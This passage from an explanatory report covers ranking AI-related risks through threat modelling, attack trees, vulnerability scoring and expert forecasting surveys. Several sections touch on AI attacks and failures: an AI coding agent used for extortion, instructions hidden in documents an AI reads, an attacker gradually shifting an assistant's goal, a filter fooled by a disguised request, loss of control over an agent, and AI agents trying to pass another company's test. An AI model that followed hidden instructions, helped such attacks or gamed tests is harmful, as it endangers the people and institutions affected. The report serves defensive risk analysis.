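| One provider, 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.2% | £0.9 million |
| Every firm can use either of two providers, 1% each | 0.01 | 0.01% | £0.05 million |

Expected loss can therefore reflect shared failure, as long as the analyst estimates the damage for all the firms together. Even then, an average of £4.6 million a year does not show that the loss could come as a single £460 million event, which could exhaust an insurer's reserves or overwhelm a government's repair teams.

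The table also suggests that dividing a market between two providers does little good by itself. A failure of 50 firms is still far more than the others can absorb, and it is twice as likely with two providers as a total failure was with one. The large gain comes from letting every firm switch when its provider fails, but it disappears if both providers depend on the same power supply, software or cloud.

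Experience can be misleading here. The shared provider has a 90% chance of going a decade without a failure, whereas the independent firms would have about ten failures in that time. Anyone comparing the two records after ten years would probably conclude that the shared provider was safer.

### Are large providers more reliable?

Using a large provider may be safer, because the provider can employ specialists around the clock, keep spare data centres and repair a flaw for all its customers at once. A small firm with one server can do none of these things. If moving to a provider cuts each firm's risk from 1% to 0.2%, there are fewer failures overall and, in the example, the expected loss falls slightly below that of independent systems.

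However, the improvement has to be large. In the example, the shared provider must have a failure rate below about 0.22% to match the independent systems, which is less than a quarter of the average firm's rate. A single firm would switch for a much smaller improvement. At a failure rate of 0.5%, each firm halves its own risk, but the total expected loss more than doubles to £2.3 million. Firms can therefore make individually sensible decisions and still create a larger risk for the country, because much of the extra cost falls on other firms' customers.

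Financial Express cites a tracker that counted 62 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January 2020 and 10 November 2026, including 18 in 2026. The annual rate rose from about seven before 2026 to about 21 during it. The providers may have become less reliable, or the tracker may have become better at finding outages. The growth of the providers' services may also have created more opportunities for failure.

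A major outage rarely takes down a provider's whole service. The longest Azure outage on the tracker's list in 2026 lasted 22 hours but affected only one region, in the western United States. Customers who had spread their systems across several regions could have kept working. The chance of a provider's whole service failing at once must be far lower than the number of outages suggests, but a few years of data are too few to measure it well.

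The causes of the outages slightly weaken the argument for large providers. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes that year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, with cyber attacks playing a smaller part. A large provider's security team helps most against attacks. Its size does less to prevent bugs, and one automated change can reach all its customers.

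Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the downtime of similar firms before and after they moved to a large provider, including rare large outages. They would also need to know how often rival providers fail at the same time. If that almost never happens, a second contract offers real protection, but frequent joint failures would suggest that the providers share a dependency. The most direct test is for hospitals and banks to stop using their main AI provider for a day, under controlled conditions, and record which services stop. If most of these institutions carried on with little trouble, concentration among AI providers would look more like a competition problem than a security risk.

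## What does threat modelling contribute to a ranking?

Nobody can sensibly rank "AI attacks on hospitals" against a power cut, because the phrase covers everything from one scam email to a month without patient records. Threat modelling replaces the phrase with specific scenarios that analysts can compare. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that deals with adversaries. Engineers do similar work for accidents.

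### From a worry to a scenario

For Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario has a starting hazard or threat, the conditions it needs, the events that follow in causal order, the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final harm. For a deliberate attack, the analyst also has to describe the attacker. An invented hospital example might look like this:

| Element | Hospital example |
|---|---|
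| Actor | One professional hacker |
| Motive | A ransom payment |
| Resources | Several weeks, up to $10,000 and an AI coding agent |
| Target | The patient records of one hospital |
| Steps | Get into the network, spread to the records system, then lock or copy the records |
| Safeguards | Staff training, software updates, barriers inside the network, backups |
| Consequence | Postponed operations if the records are locked, loss of privacy if they are copied |

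*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent for this example, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month in early 2025, demanding up to $500,000.

The choice of actor can greatly change the size of the risk. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that the world has 10,000 to 100,000 hackers with roughly the resources in the table, but only 100 to 1,000 actors at the level of a well-known criminal group, with ten experienced people and up to $1 million for an operation. These counts come from a small survey. If they are roughly right, and AI let each individual hacker do what such a group can do now, about 100 times as many actors could carry out the attack.

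AI companies often leave this information out when they set danger thresholds. Amazon's threshold for cyber attacks refers to helping a "moderately skilled actor", while OpenAI's "High" threshold describes what a model can do without specifying who would use it. Jackson and colleagues complain that such thresholds typically aren't based on a specific threat model.

### Finding the possible attacks

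Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in the late 1990s as a checklist of six kinds of attack on a system. In the hospital, someone could pretend to be a doctor (spoofing), alter a dose in a patient's record (tampering), or deny having altered it because the system keeps no log (repudiation). They could also read records without permission (information disclosure), make the system unavailable (denial of service), or turn an ordinary account into an administrator's (elevation of privilege). Going through all six for each part of the system helps analysts notice gaps, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to try each attack.

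ATT&CK is more useful for that. This public catalogue, run by the American non-profit MITRE, groups the techniques of real attackers by purpose, such as getting in, spreading or stealing data. MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting a model's training data or hiding instructions in a document the model will read. The hospital could use ATT&CK to prepare for a hacker who uses AI, and ATLAS to protect its own AI booking assistant.

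Both catalogues contain known techniques, although ATLAS also includes demonstrations by researchers. STRIDE may be better for anticipating a new attack, because its categories don't depend on what attackers have done.

### An attack tree for the hospital

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and divides it into smaller steps. At an "and" branch, the attacker needs every step to succeed, so the analyst multiplies the steps' probabilities of success. At an "or" branch, the attacker needs only one step to succeed, so the analyst multiplies the steps' probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from 1.

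Suppose the hacker wants to gain leverage over the hospital, either by locking its records when it has no usable backup or by copying them. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that any earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get in by tricking a member of staff | 20% |
| Get in through an unrepaired software flaw | 10% |
| Get in through a supplier's account | 5% |
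| Spread to the records system | 30% |
| Lock the records | 60% |
| Make the backups unusable | 40% |
| Copy the records | 50% |

The hacker needs only one way in, so the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95), or 31.6%. Locking the records works only if the backups are also unusable, so its chance of working is 0.60 × 0.40, or 24%. Copying the records is an alternative, so the chance that at least one of the two works is 1 − (0.76 × 0.50), or 62%. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is 0.316 × 0.30 × 0.62, or about 5.9%.

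To find out which step matters most, the analyst can halve each probability in turn:

| Change | Chance that the hacker gains a hold | Chance of locked records and no backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| Tricking staff, 20% to 10% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Software flaw, 10% to 5% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Spreading, 30% to 15% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Unusable backups, 40% to 20% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Copying, 50% to 25% | 4.1% | 2.3% |

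Spreading through the network matters most, because every successful attack depends on it. Tricking staff is the easiest way in, but halving its chance of success lowers the hacker's overall chance by only about a quarter, because the hacker has other routes. Better backups hardly change that overall chance, but they halve the chance of the outcome that would stop operations, so a hospital that cares mainly about treating patients should value them as highly as barriers inside its network.

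The same calculation shows what AI adds. Suppose that without AI the hacker would have had a 10% chance of tricking staff and a 5% chance of exploiting a flaw, making the overall risk 3.5%. AI doubled the hacker's chances on two routes, but the overall risk rose by only about two-thirds. If AI had instead doubled the chance of spreading, the overall risk would have doubled. A developer with time for only one test would learn more about this scenario by testing whether its model helps an intruder spread than by testing how well it writes scam emails.

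Real attacks sometimes reveal such a bottleneck. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had built. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyber attacks ever. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* treats this as evidence that making such tools had been the hard part and attackers could already manage the rest.

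The arithmetic is valid only if the three ways in are independent. In practice, a hospital that trains its staff badly may also be slow to update its software. Depending on how much the ways in overlap, the chance of getting in could range from 20% to 35%, which puts the total between 3.7% and 6.5%. The error from assuming independence is small compared with the uncertainty in the invented probabilities.

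### Accidents with the same result

The hospital could also lose its records by accident. Engineers would trace the causes with a fault tree, which has the same "and" and "or" branches as an attack tree. Suppose the hospital's own AI agent has a 2% chance each year of deleting the live records by mistake, and the backups have a 5% chance of failing when staff need them. The hospital loses its records only if both happen, so its chance of losing them this way is 0.1% each year.

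Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the loss. Here the set is the deletion and the failed backup. But if the agent also has permission to delete the backups, and the same mistaken command would reach them, that one error causes the loss and the chance of loss rises to 2%.

Analysts can compare this accident directly with the extortion attempt. If the hospital faces one such attempt a year, it has a 2.3% chance each year of losing its records to a hacker. That loss is about 23 times as likely as the accident when the agent can't touch the backups, but the two are almost equally likely when it can. Both figures give the chance of the same loss over the same period, so nobody has to weigh deaths against money.

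An event tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about what happens next. Touzet and colleagues start one with the release of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes and lacks sufficient safeguards. They then ask whether criminals adapt it, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the attackers break into critical infrastructure. The possible outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

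A bow-tie diagram joins the two kinds of tree around one central event. In Touzet and colleagues' example, that event is people losing control of a powerful AI agent. Its causes are on the left, with barriers such as limits on computing power, and its consequences are on the right, with measures such as an internationally coordinated shutdown. Emergency planners work mostly on the right-hand side.

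System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits accidents in which no component breaks. Analysts treat the system as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive feedback, then look for unsafe control actions. In one of Touzet and colleagues' examples, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a biological laboratory protocol, and the human override comes too late. STPA fits AI agents well because an agent can do damage while its software is running normally. But STPA doesn't show how often an unsafe action will happen, so analysts can't rank it from STPA alone.

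### Why severity is not risk

Security teams usually have more software flaws than they can repair at once, and many rank them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the Base score covers only qualities that stay the same over time and for every user, such as how difficult the flaw is to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do to the system. The score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or what the system is for.

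The scores also rest on expert judgement. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, sorted 15 million possible combinations of characteristics into 270 groups and asked experts which of two groups was more severe. It used their answers to rank the groups with the Elo method, which ranks chess players from the results of their games. Five people then marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical. In the experts' opinion, a flaw with a score of 8 is therefore more severe than one with a score of 4, but not necessarily twice as severe.

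The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies only CVSS Base scores, and its *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". If a software maker announces a flaw without details, NVD staff assume the worst and give it a 10. Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed* reports that more than half of the 25,000-plus flaws disclosed in 2022 had high or critical Base scores, so a company that repaired those first would have had over 12,000 to repair.

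Ranking flaws by CVSS score can put a much smaller risk first. Suppose that a flaw on an isolated training computer has a score of 9.8, a 0.5% chance of exploitation in the next year and a possible loss of £10,000. Its expected loss is £50. Another flaw, on the hospital's records system, has a score of only 6.5, but a 20% chance of exploitation in the same year and a possible loss of £2 million give it an expected loss of £400,000. Users can add information about current attacks and their own systems to the CVSS score. FIRST considers the result much closer to a measure of risk, but each organisation has to add this information itself.

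OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has proposed a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March. The formula starts from the CVSS Base score and closes part of the gap between that score and 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for characteristics such as acting without human approval or keeping a long-term memory. T is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. M ranges from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

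In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but the assistant's characteristics add up to 6.5, so the final score is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 7.1. OWASP sensibly concludes from such a large increase that the owner should restrict what the assistant can do as well as repair the flaw.

The scores are much less useful for deciding which problem to deal with first. Seven of OWASP's ten examples score as critical and the other three as high. An attack that extorts a chief executive with a faked identity scores 9.3, while one that makes an agent shut off a city's water supply scores 9.2. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so someone who follows its advice would give both attacks the same priority, even though shutting off the water would affect far more people.

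Evidence of real attacks also has little effect on the score of a severe flaw. In OWASP's example of an agent that misuses its tools, the CVSS score is 9.4 and F is 9. The final score is 9.9 if attackers are exploiting the flaw and 9.7 if nobody has reported an exploit, and both scores count as critical.

### What a threat model leaves open

Scenarios can't be ranked by risk until someone estimates the probability and loss for each. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, and existing benchmarks differ widely. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, sets its threshold at $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion.

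Threat modellers can list only the threats they have thought of, an objection long made to nuclear risk studies. Before July 2026, a security team at Hugging Face might well have listed criminals, hostile states and disgruntled employees as possible attackers, but it would have been less likely to list hundreds of AI agents trying to pass another company's test.

Attackers also change their plans when defences improve. Suppose the hospital trains its staff, which cuts the hacker's chance of tricking them from 20% to 10%. In the tree, the overall risk falls to 4.3%. But if the hacker puts the effort into software flaws instead and raises the chance of success there from 10% to 20%, the risk returns to 5.9%. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem, because attackers learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues warn that treating each phishing attempt as independent and equally likely to succeed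 would underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

Practitioners reply that analysts still need scenarios to produce numbers that anyone can check. Breaking a risk into parts at least shows people where they disagree. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed about 20 experts and forecasters, who broadly agreed on the scale of the danger but disagreed about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level hackers are. The sample is small, but further research could address both disagreements.

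The hospital can also test some of its estimates. It could hire security specialists to attempt the attack, starting from an ordinary staff account. If they reached the records system in seven of ten attempts, the 30% estimate for spreading would look much too low. Replacing it with 70% would raise the estimated overall risk from 5.9% to about 14%, and the hospital would know which defence to improve first.

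## How far can experts' probability estimates be trusted?

Analysts usually ask experts to estimate the probability of events that are rare or have never happened. A hospital can hire someone to attack its network as a test, but nobody can stage an AI catastrophe to find out how likely it is. The value of the experts' estimates depends on how the analysts asked for them and whether the experts have ever learned how their earlier estimates turned out.

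### How structured elicitation works

Analysts set the procedure before they see any estimates, starting with who counts as an expert. A panel on AI-assisted cyber attacks might need people who build AI models, people who defend networks and people who study criminals, since each group knows a different part of the problem.

They then define the event. If the question is about "a major AI cyber attack", one expert may picture a day without email and another a month without electricity, and their estimates will differ even if they agree completely about the future. A better question is whether, before the end of 2030, an attack using AI-written malware will cut off electricity to at least a million people for a day. That leaves much less to argue about, though people could still disagree about whether AI wrote the malware.

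Experts should give their estimates as numbers, because words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people. For a quantity such as the cost of an attack, analysts often ask for a low, a middle and a high figure, which the expert thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true value.

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons, and can revise their answers between rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and reading the reasons helps people notice when they have misunderstood a question. But experts may move their estimates towards the middle because it feels safer, so agreement in the last round doesn't show that the panel is right.

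### One panel, three answers

Finally, the analysts combine the answers, and their choice of formula can matter more than the choice of experts. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.6%, but the median, the middle answer, is 2%.

A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10% becomes 1/9. The analyst multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability, which here is 2.9%.

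| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 12.6% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | 20.6% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 12.6% | 2% | 1.2% |

The mean depends mostly on the most worried expert, who contributes 10 of the 12.6 percentage points. That is reasonable if each expert is equally likely to be the one who understands the problem, because a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 50% is worrying. One extreme estimate has little effect on the median, but the median ignores how far apart the other estimates are. The geometric mean of odds reflects the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, which barely affects the ordinary mean, but a single estimate of zero makes the combined estimate zero.

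### Weighting experts by their accuracy

All three formulas treat the experts as equally good. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft in the Netherlands, developed a method that allows for differences between them. The experts also answer perhaps ten or twenty test questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn, giving a low, middle and high figure for each.

Suppose there are 20 such questions. For a well-calibrated expert, about one true answer should fall below the low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high figure. Expert G's results are 1, 8, 10 and 1. Expert H's are 6, 4, 4 and 6, so 12 of the 20 true answers lie outside ranges that should have held about 18 of them. By Cooke's calculation, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance is about 97% for G's results and about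 one in a million for H's. Analysts multiply this probability by a score that rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise avoid surprises by making every range enormous. The product determines how much weight each expert gets, and here nearly all of it goes to G.

Researchers have tested the method on several dozen completed studies. The early tests used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which made the method look better than it was. Later tests set the weights with some of the questions and judged the result with the rest. Weighting by accuracy still beat equal weighting in most studies, though by a smaller margin. The tests also showed that overconfidence like H's is common among real experts.

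The method works best when the test questions resemble the real ones. An expert on dams can answer questions about dams that have already failed. There are no past AI catastrophes, so the test questions would have to cover something else, such as next year's fraud losses or benchmark scores, and skill at predicting those may not carry over.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to compare 24 risks from AI with one another. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy. The experts answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

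For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies continue what they do now without further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

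These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm in five years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI "race" | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
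| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, in which researchers repeatedly draw a random sample of experts from the panel and recalculate the average. The intervals show how much the result might change with a different selection of similar experts. If all the experts share a mistaken assumption, the estimate can be badly wrong even if the interval is narrow. Three of the risks have the same severity score and all five intervals overlap, so the order within the table means little.

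Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, they gave five risks at least that chance: 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyber attacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment and for centralisation of power. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics fell the most, by ten percentage points each, to 12% and 7%. No estimate fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

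The experts also judged users and the public to be most exposed, along with the information, finance and national security sectors. They gave governments and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsibility for prevention. On both questions, they agreed most about the extreme cases. Saeri and colleagues point out that better evidence could settle some disagreements about exposure, but that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values.

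Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so the order of the risks partly depends on which experts rated each one. The estimate for environmental harm comes from at most 34 people, all of whom claimed expertise in it. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 27% chose weapons and cyber attacks and 24% chose centralisation of power, which fits the severity ratings. But overreliance on AI ranked 8th among the concerns and only 20th by severity.

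### Do the 24 estimates fit together?

If 18 independent catastrophes each have a 10% chance of happening within five years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Treating all 24 risks as independent gives roughly 80% even with pragmatic mitigations. Either figure would mean we should expect an AI catastrophe by 2030.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference. They never asked for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. Correlation can greatly change the answer. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI development goes badly wrong by 2030. If it does, each of the 18 catastrophes independently has a 40% chance of happening; otherwise, none happens. Each catastrophe still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is about 25%.

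Correlation does not change the expected number of catastrophes, however. Adding the probabilities in the table to 10% for each of the other 13 risks and 5% for each of the remaining six gives about 2.5 catastrophes in five years, whether or not the risks are connected. If disasters tend to happen together, there will be more quiet periods, but also more disasters in the bad ones. If 2.5 seems implausible, the explanation must be in the categories, the definition of a catastrophe or the experts' judgement.

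The categories overlap a good deal. If terrorists used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed two million people, the attack could count under both "weapons and cyber attacks" and "dangerous capabilities", as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. If a company had released the system too early to beat a rival, the attack could also count under "competitive dynamics" and perhaps "governance failure". A race between companies could cause a catastrophe, so its 16.6% probably includes many of the same events as the other categories, and the 2.5 catastrophes could be a single event counted several times.

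The definition is also very wide. One of its examples of catastrophic damage to infrastructure is "multiple countries without power", which would fit the Iberian power failure of 2025, though that lasted less than a day. The full definition requires a "continental to global" collapse, but an expert answering quickly might overlook that. The same scale treats losses of $100 billion as equal to a million deaths, which raises the separate question of how to measure different harms in common units.

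Experts may also have disagreed about how to count financial harm. One wrote that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the harm from AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over five years that adds up to $100 billion, which is enough to be catastrophic if annual losses accumulate, but not if the harm has to come from one event. Another asked whether to count all the harm in which AI plays a part (total risk) or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI (uplift). The two readings give different probabilities.

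Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". When a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Nobody has checked whether this is true of the panel's estimates. The estimates are good evidence that people who study these risks consider several of them serious, but poor evidence that any one risk has a 10% chance rather than, say, 2%. Saeri and colleagues find their results consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which is too wide a margin to distinguish 10% from 2%.

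### AI, nuclear war and pathogens in one tournament

The Delphi study compares AI risks only with one another. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more useful for comparing AI with other dangers, because the same people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and pathogens. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on one of these dangers, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

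Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median estimates for all causes together. Domain experts estimated a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. Superforecasters estimated 9% and 1%. The tournament's percentages can't be compared directly with the Delphi study's, because the tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths rather than one million, and its figures are medians rather than means.

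For extinction by 2100, the median estimates for individual causes were much lower:

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The experts' estimates were about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. The gap in percentage points was largest for AI, but both groups put the risk from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for the other dangers, which suggests that people differ in their general level of alarm as well as in their views on AI. This is mildly encouraging for ranking risks, because general alarm raises all of a person's estimates without changing their order.

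The ranking is less reliable further down. Superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction and considered nuclear war about seven times as likely to do so. By contrast, the philosopher Toby Ord guessed in *The Precipice* that engineered pandemics were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe over roughly the same period. The ranking for extinction also may not hold for smaller disasters, because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without coming close to killing everyone.

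The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' views closer, and paid participants for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, neither group had changed the other's views much. They suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm their existing views, which is easier when no outcome can prove anyone wrong for decades. Consistent with this, people who were strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

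Some participants give a more ordinary explanation in comments under the institute's announcement. They describe hastily written notes, feedback that took more than a week to arrive, and teammates identified only by anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament may therefore show only that exchanging written comments for months doesn't change many minds.

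### What happened to the short-term forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated the pace of AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
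| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but this is limited evidence that their estimate of the danger is better too. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are close to being one result. The questions were also about what AI can do, and people who agree about that may still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

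Experts did worse than superforecasters on clean energy. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the true figure was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, experts by more. Perhaps specialists expect more change in their own field than generalists do, which would explain why they did better when change was fast and worse when it was slow. A handful of questions is too few to establish this.

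Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply predicting no change or extending the existing trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about the dangers up to 2100, which is the most important result for anyone ranking risks. Weighting participants by accuracy, as Cooke's method does, would therefore probably change the long-term estimates little, because those who gained influence would hold much the same mixture of opinions as those who lost it.

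### The 2026 updates

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' answers came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A planner who sees only the average answer may therefore think the panel is much more confident than its members are.

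In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Respondents answered on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The two groups had failed to persuade each other in the tournament, but they moved closer together as they watched AI improve.

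Experts' estimates may still be moving too slowly. The same survey asked about the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a new model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

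The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports another survey, conducted in May and June, about harm from AI. Both experts and superforecasters considered a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. For many questions, they gave separate estimates for different speeds of AI progress. These estimates come closer to measuring uplift than a single probability does, because they show how much of the danger the respondents attribute to rapid progress.

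### Worried experts

People who already fear a technology are more likely to study its dangers and to answer a long survey about them. Saeri and colleagues accepted volunteers, and only 20% of the people whose invitations they could track completed the survey. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. A similar doubt applies to the Australian survey because a campaigning charity ran it.

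People who study a danger also know more about it, but their estimates are easier to trust when events can test them. Volcanoes erupt fairly often, so a volcanologist who exaggerates will be found out, but forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way. The superforecasters provide better evidence because most of them had no connection to the study of AI risk. They gave much lower probabilities than the experts but still ranked AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction. Selection may therefore explain a good part of the experts' level of concern without explaining AI's rank.

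To test whether specialists who volunteer for surveys give different estimates from other specialists, researchers could choose specialists at random from a professional register, pay them enough that most agree to take part, and compare their answers with those of volunteers.

### Anchoring

The wording of a question can change answers by far more than groups disagree. In a survey alongside the tournament, 912 American college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute gave people examples of very low probabilities and asked for odds in the form "1 in x". The estimates fell from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 20 million.

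A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, expected the wording to have a weaker effect on tournament participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That seems likely, but another commenter replied that a weaker effect could still lower superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand and experts' by a factor of ten thousand. The order of the risks might stay the same even then if the wording affected them all equally, but nobody has shown that it does.

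The layout of the Delphi study's form may have anchored the experts' estimates. Someone who knew nothing about a risk and divided 100 points evenly among the five severity levels would give catastrophe 20%, close to the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The panel did not just split the points evenly, since that would give an average severity of 3 and the leading risks scored nearly 3.5. But an expert who believes the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 has to enter 0.01 points, while 5 points seems a modest answer. This could be why no risk, not even exposure to toxic content, got less than 5% for catastrophe. A repeat of the study could test this by splitting the top level into three. If the total for those three were well above the original figure, the form's layout would explain part of the result.

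Analysts can make mistakes with wording too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its standing panel to predict how the panel would later judge the speed of AI progress, but the first report presented the answers as the members' own probabilities. The institute corrected the report after readers noticed, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

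Weather forecasters improve because they find out every day whether it rained. People who estimate the chance of extinction get no such feedback, and even ordinary security forecasts provide little. Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 4% chance of attacks that disrupt critical infrastructure in G20 countries, and by June 2026 no attack had met the criteria. That result was likely whether the true chance was 4% or 1%.

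Forecasters could learn more about whether their low probabilities are too high by answering hundreds of questions about small AI incidents. If 100 similar but unrelated events each have a 4% chance of happening, there is less than a 2% chance that none of them happens. If each has a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none happens. Forecasters would still have to assume that small incidents are a guide to large ones. The evidence so far is mixed. The tournament's forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests, but the experts and forecasters consulted before Hong and colleagues' biology trial overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory.

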